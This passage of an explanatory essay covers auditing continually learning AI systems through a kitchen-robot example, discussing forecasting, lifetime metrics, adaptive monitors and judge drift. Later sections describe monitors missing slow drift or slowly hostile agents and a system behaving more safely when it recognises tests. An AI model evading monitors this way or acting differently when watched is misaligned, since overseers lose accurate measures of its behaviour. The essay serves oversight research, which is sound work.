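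The maker needs a random sample of robots to estimate how common a problem is, but should also choose some robots for their unusual histories, such as those with very large memories, recent repairs, frequent human interventions or owners who praise speed. Results from the two samples should stay separate, because the robots chosen for their histories would distort the estimate for the fleet.

The same reasoning applies to different kinds of behaviour within one robot. In Li's experiments, a monitor that combined all topics never detected a mild decline in one of them, even when its budget increased. Separate monitors for each topic detected it with the same budgets. If a robot has become careless about the deep fryer, hundreds of perfect results with towels and dishes will dilute the evidence. However, separate monitors need stricter thresholds, or their false alarms will add up.

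### Simulating a robot's later life

The Oxford Martin essay argues that even thorough testing before release doesn't make later audits unnecessary. Its example is an imaginary coding assistant that learns from its users. When the assistant refuses a request, some users object that they are security professionals, and most of them are telling the truth. The assistant learns that people who object are usually legitimate, so it refuses less and less often. Its release report no longer describes how it behaves, even though nobody has attacked it. A kitchen robot could likewise learn to refuse less often if its owner always objects "I'm only next door" and is usually telling the truth.

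Memory makes gradual changes in values harder to audit. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that developers could give a system an artificial memory as large as a real one before release, but reproducing the chains of cause and effect that build up over months of use would be much more difficult. For instance, a real helper's memory might link a failed dinner, a shortcut it tried afterwards, the owner's praise and three later evenings when it relied on that praise. Fifty invented notes about cooking wouldn't be connected in this way. The essay suggests that ordinary audits may be enough for systems whose learning stays limited and readable.

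Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to track the whole course of a system's behaviour, and propose starting before release. Evaluators would put many copies through long simulated lives. They would write some of the experiences themselves, generate others with simulated users who react to the system, and let the system choose some of its own activities. At intervals, they would pause learning and test each copy. For the kitchen robot, one simulated year might include a patient owner, while others might include a family that complains about every delay or a broken smoke alarm.

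These lives would show which kinds of behaviour the robot can develop and how often each one appears. They would also provide training data for a monitor that forecasts a robot's later behaviour from its current state and likely experiences. If the monitor gave a robot a 30% chance of breaking the stove rule within two months, the maker could audit it early. Such a forecast is useful only if about 30% of the robots that receive it go on to break the rule.

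Pacchiardi and colleagues do not report building this system and identify two possible obstacles to it. The first is sensitivity to small differences. Suppose the difference between two nearly identical robots doubles every week. After ten weeks, a difference of 0.001 grows to about 1. Measuring the robots ten times more precisely would extend a useful forecast by only a little over three weeks. Weather forecasts have the same limitation, even though meteorologists know the equations well.

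The other obstacle is that learning may lead to any of several stable end states. A robot might, for example, have a caution level between 0 and 1. Above 0.5, it calls the owner into the kitchen before cooking, the owner gets used to coming, and its caution rises towards 1. Below 0.5, it cooks alone, nothing bad happens, and its caution falls towards 0. If every simulation starts at 0.8, caution will rise towards 1 in all of them. If a repair or an impatient guest then lowers a real robot's caution to 0.49, it will fall towards 0, an outcome the evaluators have never seen in simulation.

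A single pair of diverging robots can demonstrate sensitivity, and a single bad life can reveal a dangerous end state, but no number of good lives can rule out either obstacle. Even after 100 lives without a bad ending, the upper bound on the chance of one is still about 3%, by the 3/n rule, and that bound covers only the kinds of lives the evaluators thought to simulate.

It is not yet known whether real learning systems behave this way. The customer-service agent that began granting refunds too freely after one high rating is consistent with sensitivity to a small event. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest making systems easier to forecast, for example with update rules that bring nearby states closer together, limits on how much a system may learn before its next check, and automatic pauses when its behaviour becomes hard to predict. All three would make the robot learn less from each home,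 which a maker of personalised robots may be reluctant to accept.

### Four measures of a changing robot

Auditors also need an agreed way to report what happened over a robot's life. Nguyen and colleagues propose four measures for humanoids. Suppose the household gets a new oven, and the robot's success rate at cooking dinner falls from 90% to 50%, then rises to 70%, 80% and 86% over the next three learning steps. If recovery means returning to within 5% of the old rate, which is 85.5%, the robot recovers three steps after the drop.

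| Measure | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation rate | 1 divided by the steps needed to recover | 1/3 |
| Transient cost | Total performance lost up to and including recovery | 40 + 20 + 10 + 4 = 74 percentage points |
| Forgetting rate | Average drop from the best past performance on each earlier skill | Drops of 0, 6 and 9 points give an average of 5 |
| Safety-regression rate | Share of steps at which the robot is outside its permitted safe region | 3 of 20 steps, or 15% |

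Using the measures together makes trade-offs easier to detect, since a robot that adapts very quickly but forgets a great deal would look good on the adaptation rate alone. The measures also reflect bad weeks that fall between two good audits. But Nguyen and colleagues warn that slow recovery may be due to an unusually difficult change rather than a poor learning method, so comparisons are fair only if the robots face similar changes. A robot that can choose its own tasks may also get a misleadingly high score by avoiding those it is likely to fail.

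The safety-regression rate is the most important measure for constraints, but it has weaknesses. It counts a version that lights an unattended burner once in 50 evenings the same as one that does so every evening. It also requires a known boundary for the safe region, but in practice the auditor has to estimate from tests whether a version is inside it. With only 67 scenes per step, those tests would miss many small regressions. The forgetting rate can't make up for these weaknesses because it is averaged over 50 skills, so losing one completely causes a drop of only two points. An audit report should therefore list each protected behaviour separately, with its worst result since the baseline.

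### Monitors that learn too

Between audits, a maker may rely on a monitor that runs continuously. If the robot changes and the monitor doesn't, the monitor can become useless. Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, tested this with 434 recorded runs of four vision-language-action models on small physical arms. Their monitor reads the model's internal activity and predicts whether the current attempt will fail. They measured how often it gave a failed attempt a higher risk score than a successful attempt at the same task, where guessing would score 0.5.

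After some runs of one task, the recordings switched without warning to another task or version of the model. One monitor stayed frozen. The other adjusted its last layer after every attempt, based only on whether the attempt had succeeded. An anchor pulled it towards its original settings.

| Monitor | Before the switch | All runs after the switch | Runs 21–30 after the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
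| Frozen | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Adapting | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

After the switch, the adapting monitor did better than the frozen one with all four models, although it was no better in the first ten runs. When nothing had changed, it did worse than the frozen one. It also did better than a monitor reset at exactly the right moment, which scored 0.61. In simulation, it did better than the frozen one in four of five sets of tests, but by smaller amounts.

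These scores are modest. A monitor that scores 0.66 ranks about one pair in three in the wrong order. Jadhav and colleagues tested the method by replaying recorded runs, not yet on a live robot, and had too little real data to set a reliable alarm threshold. They also assume that every attempt comes with a correct label.

That assumption is the main problem for a constraint. The monitor predicts whether the robot will fail at its task. If a household labels every good dinner a success, an adapting monitor will learn that unattended burners carry little risk, and it will lose its sensitivity to the stove rule as the robot does. To prevent this, the labels would have to record how the robot made dinner as well as whether it succeeded.

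Someone therefore has to audit the monitor. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) warns that an evaluator's blind spots can grow if its makers revise it using examples it selected. For instance, if the monitor never flags unattended pots, reviewers never see them, and the next monitor trains on data in which they count as normal. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that whatever proposes an update should not be the only thing that evaluates it. A maker could follow this advice by giving the monitor to a separate team that has its own data and the authority to stop a release.

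Li offers a way to tell whether the monitored system or the model judging it has changed. People label a fixed set of examples, and the current judge rescores them at regular intervals. Changes in the monitored system can't affect these examples, so if their scores move, the judge must have changed. In one test, the judge model's developer had effectively replaced it with a newer version. The method detected this in all 60 runs and never attributed the change to the monitored system. When a stricter scoring prompt caused the change, the method identified the source correctly in 110 of 120 runs.

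A kitchen version could use recorded evenings on which people have marked every broken rule. A monitor like Jadhav and colleagues' reads the robot's internal activity, which changes when a newly trained policy processes an old recording. A different score could therefore come from either the policy or the monitor. The auditor should also save the activity that the approved baseline produced on those recordings and give it directly to each new monitor, so that only a change in the monitor can alter the score.

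A monitor that treats recent behaviour as normal may accept slow drift. *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) presents this as a fundamental trade-off. Monitors of learning agents have to adapt, but adaptive ones can miss an agent that turns hostile slowly enough. The paper's result concerns deliberate attackers, but ordinary drift can get past an adaptive monitor in the same way, as it did with the moving anchor. The maker can run two monitors, an adaptive one to catch sudden faults and one that compares behaviour with the fixed, approved baseline to catch slow change.

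### When a robot recognises a test

All these audits depend on a robot behaving in tests as it does at home. The Oxford Martin essay suggests that a system that keeps learning might learn to recognise signs of an evaluation, such as formal wording or systematic questions, and behave more cautiously when it notices them. This could happen without any intention to deceive. For example, a kitchen robot could learn to be more careful around a mannequin because people correct it whenever one is sitting at the table. The essay presents no measurements of this effect.

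If the robot behaves better when it recognises a test, extra tests won't help. Suppose its unsafe rate at home is 11%, but it recognises nine tests in ten and behaves perfectly in those. Its measured rate will be 1.1%, almost the same as the baseline's, and running ten times as many scenes will only make the auditor more confident in that incorrect rate.

Chan, in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, describes the related risk that a system learns from repeated evaluations and adapts to them. Testing a copy of the robot and then discarding the copy keeps the robot from learning directly from the test. The maker also has to keep test results out of the training data and avoid retraining the robot repeatedly until it passes the same scenes.

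Auditors can also check whether the robot behaves differently in tests than in ordinary use. With the household's consent and the stove's gas disconnected, they might hide some tests among normal chores. They might also compare the audit with logs of similar evenings at home. If the robot waits in every test kitchen but its logs show burners lit in empty rooms, auditors should give the logs more weight.

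The Oxford Martin essay also suggests examining the network itself. If researchers had identified the 50 internal features that produce refusals, an auditor could check after every update whether those features still worked, perhaps before any change in behaviour appeared. But current methods describe a network at a fixed moment, and researchers have no mature way to track such features while the network keeps learning.
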